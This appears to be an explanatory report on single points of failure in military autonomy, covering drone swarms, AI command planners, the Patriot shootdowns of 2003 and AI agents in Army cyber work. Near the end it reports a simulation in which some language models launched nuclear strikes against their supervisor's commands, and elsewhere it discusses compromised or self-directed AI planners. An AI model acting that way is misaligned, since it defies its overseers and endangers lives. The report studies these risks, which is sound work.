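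Owen Brown and Paul Eremenko, who promoted the idea at DARPA, argued in 2006 that ordinary cost comparisons were unfair to such *fractionated* satellites, because a single satellite may be cheaper if everything goes to plan, but separate ones are worth more when launches fail or needs change. Mohsen Mosleh, Kia Dalili and Babak Heydari later modelled this choice in *Distributed or Monolithic?*. In their model, separation is worthwhile only when the uncertainty is large enough to justify its extra cost. DARPA cancelled F6 in 2013 without launching the planned satellites, so the idea was never fully tested in orbit.

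The following calculation shows how much depends on the radio links. Suppose a mission needs four functions, each of which fails independently with probability $f$. One option is two complete satellites that cannot share parts. The other is eight modules, two for each function, in which any working set of four can do the job. The chances of success are

$$P_{\text{complete}} = 1-\bigl[1-(1-f)^4\bigr]^2, \qquad P_{\text{modules}} = (1-f^2)^4 .$$

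| Chance that each function fails | Two complete satellites | Eight modules | Chance of link failure that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.6% | 99.0% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 65.1% | 84.9% | 23% |

The separate modules do better because a failed sensor and a failed computer no longer disable two satellites. But the modules share one radio network. If their parts are reliable, even a 2.5% chance that jamming or a software fault brings down that network cancels the whole benefit. Separation helps more when parts fail often, which is the better argument for using it in war. However, the comparison favors separation because it leaves out the duplicate parts an ordinary satellite can carry.

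The result changes again if an enemy attacks the satellites. Two hits destroy both complete satellites. Two hits on randomly chosen modules end the mission only if they destroy both copies of the same function, and the chance of that is one in seven. But an enemy who knows which modules carry the sensors can target those two and end the mission every time. Spreading functions across modules therefore works much better if the modules look alike from outside.

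### Boats that stopped together

A group of drone boats has the physical separation planned for F6, but separate hulls don't protect the boats from faults in shared software. In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen autonomous boats had failed in a US Navy exercise off California that May. The boats, which ran Anduril's Lattice software, reportedly rejected their commands and went idle as a safety measure. Sailors warned afterwards of safety violations and possible loss of life.

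Anduril replied that such setbacks are a normal part of developing weapons and did not reveal fundamental flaws in its technology. That may be right about the technology, since tests are meant to find faults. But having multiple boats did not limit the failure, though the public accounts don't give enough detail to show whether one faulty message reached all of them or each made the same mistake independently.

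It was also doubtful that stopping was safe. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during another Navy test off California that July, one drone boat stalled and a second, from a different maker, ran into it and jumped over its deck. A stopped boat is probably safe in open water, but other boats moving nearby can hit it. In combat, a dozen idle boats would also be easy targets.

### What war does to the boundaries

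An enemy produces dangerous inputs on purpose, with decoys, false radio signals and camouflage, whereas most engineering tests assume that such inputs are rare. McClurg and Vriesenga say that many attacks on AI components alter sensor data so that the component gives the output the attacker wants. A sensor has to accept whatever reaches it, so a firewall can't block a painted decoy. If the whole fleet runs one mission program, a decoy that fools one drone may fool them all. The Air Force plans to name a single primary supplier of mission software for the first drones by summer 2027, although Military Times notes that it may buy licences from any of six companies. Keeping part of the fleet on a second program would reduce this risk if the two programs fail on different decoys.

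The enemy can also capture hardware. Iran obtained a largely intact American RQ-170 drone in 2011. Engineers can take as long as they need to read a captured drone's memory chips, and no proof about its kernel can prevent this. If all the drones use the same radio key, losing one exposes all the others. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage, provided the others stop accepting the captured drone's key. The captured mission software is harder to deal with, because the enemy can practise against it until the Air Force changes it.

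Jamming cuts the links that defenders use to contain damage. A commander who learns that one drone is compromised may have no way to tell the others to ignore it, and a drone out of contact can't receive a corrected program. Designers have to decide beforehand what a drone does when its link fails, such as continue, return home or circle. If the whole fleet follows the same rule, an enemy who learns it can use a jammer to trigger that behaviour across the fleet, much as an intruder can exploit an automatic disconnection. Setting permissions to expire helps because a captured drone then loses access without anyone having to send a message, but a long period of jamming can also cause a friendly drone to be locked out.

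War also creates pressure to change software quickly. Cantwell (2026) reports in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* that officials want to fly, criticise the result, send corrections and have an improved program the next day. Open Arsenal lists the ability to update "the entire unmanned fleet simultaneously" among A-GRA's advantages. Simultaneous updates also make failures harder to contain, because a faulty update can reach every system at once, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

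Suppose one update in a thousand contains a serious flaw that testing misses. Over 90 daily updates, the chance of sending at least one such flaw to the whole fleet is about 8.6%. If a few drones fly each update first and catch four in five of these flaws, the chance falls to 1.8%, though the rest of the fleet then waits longer for urgent fixes. The standard interface also lets operators return to an older mission program, or switch to another supplier's, without rebuilding the aircraft, which limits how long a failure lasts but cannot recover aircraft already lost.

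Many military missions fail if any one part is lost. A strike may need one drone to find the target, another to jam the radar and a third to carry the weapon. If each has a 20% chance of being lost, all three survive only 51% of the time, even if losing one doesn't make losing the others more likely. If each drone could do all three jobs, at least one would survive 99.2% of the time, though a lone survivor would work more slowly and each drone would cost more to equip.

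## AI in military command

One attack can compromise a whole group of drones if they all take orders from the same AI planner, even if each drone has its own processor and radio and can do every job. Suppose a commander tells ten drones to watch a border, and a program at headquarters plans a route for each one. An intruder who controls that program can send all ten across the border, using correctly formatted orders on the usual channel.

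### Orders that nobody questions

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that automation can remove a protection that human forces have. In a human force, an order passes down through many people who break it into smaller ones, so that "take this island" becomes instructions to steer a ship and prepare a landing craft. The force depends on these people's obedience, but they have a little room to question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. They may therefore stop a corrupted order before it is carried out.

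Units that obey perfectly would relay every order. Torges sees the drones that accompany crewed fighters as an early case because they replace human wingmen who could have hesitated. If software then takes over dividing up tasks from officers, one person or program at the top may end up directing the whole force. An outside attacker could hack that central point of control, and an insider could use it to stage a coup. The software could also make a catastrophic mistake or pursue aims of its own. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) also treats AI that is loyal to a few leaders as a major risk factor for coups.

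The risk rises well before full automation, because it depends on how few *nodes* (people or machines that pass on orders) control a decisive share of the force. Suppose an attack on any node has a 5% chance of success, and the attacker wants control of more than half the force. If one AI planner directs everything, the attacker's chance is 5%. If ten planners each direct a tenth, the attacker needs six of them, and the chance is about three in a million, provided the attacks succeed or fail independently. But if a tenth of successful attacks exploit a flaw that all ten planners share, the chance rises to about 0.5%.

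Torges overstates how safe today's military forces are when he writes that no single mistake or illegal order can now cause a catastrophe. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Torges himself borrows safeguards from nuclear command because it already puts overwhelming force under a few people's control.

### Safeguards from nuclear command

Torges groups the safeguards under three headings. The examples in the table are well-known cases from nuclear history.

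| Safeguard | Purpose | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | The force acts only on genuine orders | Coded locks on American weapons, and codes with which crews authenticate a launch order |
| Containment | One compromised node can misuse only part of the force | Warheads divided among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles |
| Soundness of command | Someone other than the commander can stop a bad order | A Soviet officer's reported objection to firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962 |

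A drone can check an order's digital signature, much as a missile crew checks a code, and reject false orders that an outsider sends by radio. The check fails against an intruder inside the AI planner, because the planner holds the signing key and will sign whatever the intruder writes.

If each planner's key works on only a quarter of the drones, a compromised planner can do less damage. The planners also need to have different weaknesses from one another and receive updates at different times, or one flaw could still compromise them all.

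Nuclear history offers much weaker models for checking whether an order is sound. American launch crews work in pairs so that no officer can launch alone, but they check whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. US doctrine, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, gives the president authority over nuclear operations. In China, that authority rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Torges offers a plausible reason for the gap, which is that authentication and containment protect a commander's control, whereas a check on the commander's own orders reduces it and usually needs the commander's consent.

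SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) reports broad agreement that people should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states have not yet defined which actions this control covers.

### What human refusal is worth

People rarely refuse orders, and when they do, it is often too late. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. Some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter crew eventually intervened, but by then most of the victims were dead.

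Adding officers to a chain of command makes it more likely that someone will stop a corrupted order, but also that someone will block a lawful one. Suppose, using invented rates, that an order passes through five officers, each with a 5% chance of stopping a corrupted order and a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a lawful one. Together they have about a 23% chance of stopping a corrupted order, and they block 4.9% of lawful ones. If one order in 10,000 is corrupted, they block about 490 lawful orders for a 23% chance of stopping the corrupted one. If they check only the 20 most dangerous orders and the corrupted one is among them, they have the same chance of stopping it but block only about one lawful order. So it makes sense to reserve such checks for orders that commit a large force or can't be undone. The calculation assumes that the officers judge independently, and real officers who share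 the same training and false reports would catch fewer corrupted orders.

A person who only approves a machine's proposals may add almost no protection. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation machine that needed an operator's confirmation to continue after an error. Harmless errors were so common that operators restarted it dozens or hundreds of times a day, and some continued through real malfunctions. There were six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) fear that commanders may similarly defer to AI advice and lose the practice that judgement needs. They argue from military theory and do not measure this effect.

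The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that control lies mainly in a system's design, since a person watching in real time can't reliably correct a badly designed system. Designers can build in refusals, and a geo-fence that no order can override is more dependable at a border than most people. But someone has to foresee the need for each rule. William Marcellino of the research organisation RAND, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, says soldiers know enough about the world to recognise an unwise act, and current public AI does not.

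In the best-known nuclear example, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack in 1983, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, discounted the alert because he knew the system was new and untested. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that he had only one alarm to weigh and time to doubt it. He might do much worse with dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

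### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, says the system mistook one aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other for a ballistic missile.

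Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But it also shot down two friendly aircraft, which made up 18% of its eleven engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same month, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even a very rare misclassification could account for a large share of the engagements.

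The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the British loss. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

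The battery then queried the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should answer automatically, but got no reply. The British inquiry concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show, so the crew did not know to follow the procedure for a failed unit. The battery could send queries in an encrypted mode but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in that mode.

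The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. The poor link may also explain why the battery lacked the codes.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired in what they believed was self-defence. US investigators found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to the Department of War's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

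The battery was loosely coupled to headquarters by the usual standard, because it could defend itself and nearby troops when its communication links were poor. That independence also removed a check on its mistakes. The inquiry lists autonomous operation as one of eight contributory factors, so a better link alone might not have saved the aircraft. Isolated batteries could also misclassify an aircraft in the same way if they used the same broad criteria.

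A person could already hold fire, which is the protection Torges fears losing. But 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the officers' skills in following other air traffic, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and better awareness of the surrounding airspace. It also warned that US air-defence systems were far from being able to match their radar tracks with one another, so connecting the battery would not automatically have given it a correct picture of the airspace.

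### Central and dispersed decisions

A large headquarters can coordinate many units, but it is a good target. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that a US general called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts" and that Chinese doctrine treats such hubs as targets. Dispersed units can keep operating if headquarters is destroyed, although they may duplicate one another's work.

Suppose ten drones must inspect ten sites. A central planner gives each drone a different site. If each drone picks a site at random, they cover $10(1-0.9^{10})$, or about 6.5, different sites on average. The table compares three arrangements when the link to the planner works only part of the time. A drone that relies on central orders does nothing when the link is down.

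| Chance that the link works | Central orders only | Drones always choose for themselves | Central orders, own choice if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 sites | 6.5 sites | 9.8 sites |
| 65% | 6.5 sites | 6.5 sites | 8.8 sites |
| 30% | 3.0 sites | 6.5 sites | 7.6 sites |

Central orders with a fallback do best in every row. Agreeing on the sites before take-off would do even better, but if a drone were lost on the way, nobody could reassign its site.

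These figures are acceptable for inspection, where a mistaken visit does little harm. If the drones carry weapons, the fallback authorizes them to attack when nobody can call them back. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper urging Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, makes this point about lost links in general. A designer can split the permissions so a drone without a link may keep watching or fly home but may not fire. The drone then loses some military value, and an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link.

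The military doctrine of *mission command* lets officers act without contact. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants to organise AI agents in the same way, with human commanders owning the risk. His own experience comes from a hobby project in which agents look for cheap computer hardware. He also cites METR tests in which Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. This is a problem for the idea because a commander who has seen an agent do something hard can't assume it will manage something easy, as one often could with a person.

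There is little direct evidence on how well dispersed AI command works. DARPA's "mosaic warfare" concept would replace a few complex platforms with many simpler ones that commanders can recombine. In 2020 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research group, published results from wargames in which teams with a mosaic force could mount more actions at once than teams with a conventional one. The games tested players' decisions, so they are weak evidence about how working software would behave under jamming or after an intruder took over part of it.

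### Agents in command and cyber operations

The American military is bringing language-model agents into command and cyber work. The January strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, includes Agent Network, a project for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The department has since launched the project with several regional commands, according to its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury. This use does not establish that the model could give orders.

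Army Cyber Command began training agents for particular jobs in April 2026. By October it had mapped a team of agents for protecting networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said a person was still in the loop for all the agents' work. A board decides which tasks an agent may do alone, according to Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, citing DefenseScoop, reports that Eubank also said no agent had yet strayed and that he wanted to loosen the restrictions step by step. Eubank's statements are about his own programme and are not backed by published test results.

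The agents' speed will make this supervision hard to keep up. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, one agent's two-day output needs more than 12 days of checking, so six or seven people would have to check full time to keep pace with it. The command will have to check samples, find faster methods of checking, or accept some work without reading it.

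Under Project Griffin, the Army also plans to use agents that respond to intrusions without waiting for an operator. Officials have not decided which actions those agents may take. An existing Army monitoring tool detects malicious activity about 90% of the time, according to the Army's principal cyber adviser. The rate of false alarms matters just as much if an agent will cut connections based on an alert.

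Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports on an investigation by The Intercept into another programme, which plans agents that would attack an enemy's systems with "minimal human oversight". Experts told The Intercept that such agents might pass through civilian networks to reach their targets. It is not known whether the programme has produced a working tool.

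Agents that prepare reports can also make a false event look confirmed. In November 1979, before such agents existed, a recorded attack scenario was mistakenly sent beyond the headquarters of NORAD, the North American air-defence command, and American aircraft took off. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) recounts the case and imagines a modern version in which AI assistants pass on a fictional missile strike without its exercise label. An officer then sees three documents that agree only because they share one false source, like the flight-planning documents with the wrong mast height. The article recommends labels that stay attached to exercise data, permissions that expire when the exercise ends, and trials in which testers deliberately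 insert such errors. It reports no case of AI causing such a mix-up.

### Automated systems on opposing sides

An air force can redesign the interface between its own planner and drones, but not the way its systems interact with an enemy's. Each side's radar signals, manoeuvres and cyber-attacks are inputs to the other side's software. Because both sides keep their software's rules secret, nobody can test the two sides' systems together in advance.

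Two automatic rules can escalate even if each looks sensible alone. In 2011 one bookseller's program on Amazon set its price for a biology book at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival's program charged 1.2706 times the first seller's price. Each full round multiplied the prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.2706 \approx 1.27,$$

and the book eventually cost more than $23 million. At that rate a $100 price would take 52 rounds to get there. The programs adjusted prices about once a day, so people had weeks to notice. Military systems that reacted to each other every second would complete 52 rounds in under a minute.

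In general, if one side answers each move with $a$ times the force and the other with $b$ times, the exchange grows whenever $ab > 1$. Each side knows only its own factor. The first bookseller could have stopped the growth by charging less than 0.79 times the rival's price, but would have needed to know the rival's rule to choose that multiple. Real forces don't respond by a fixed multiple, and they run out of weapons, so this model shows how escalation could happen but doesn't predict how likely it is.

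Simulations give some support to the concern about AI. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes a study in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as national decision-makers. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a later study of twelve models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, so Torges's assumption that machines obey perfectly may also be wrong and understate the danger. Both studies tested models that are now old, in invented crises where a nuclear strike had no real consequences.

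Armed systems can misidentify each other even on the same side. Besides the two Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board describes a 2003 incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that appeared to be an enemy missile site. People were involved in that decision, and there is no well-documented public case of two opposing military AI systems driving each other into a conflict. The fear of falling behind is easier to document. In TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*, an Army general says of network operations, "Our adversaries are doing it at machine speed and we must catch up". If both sides reason this way, each will shorten the delay in which a person could notice that something had gone wrong. A country that keeps this delay in its own systems risks losing to an opponent that does not.
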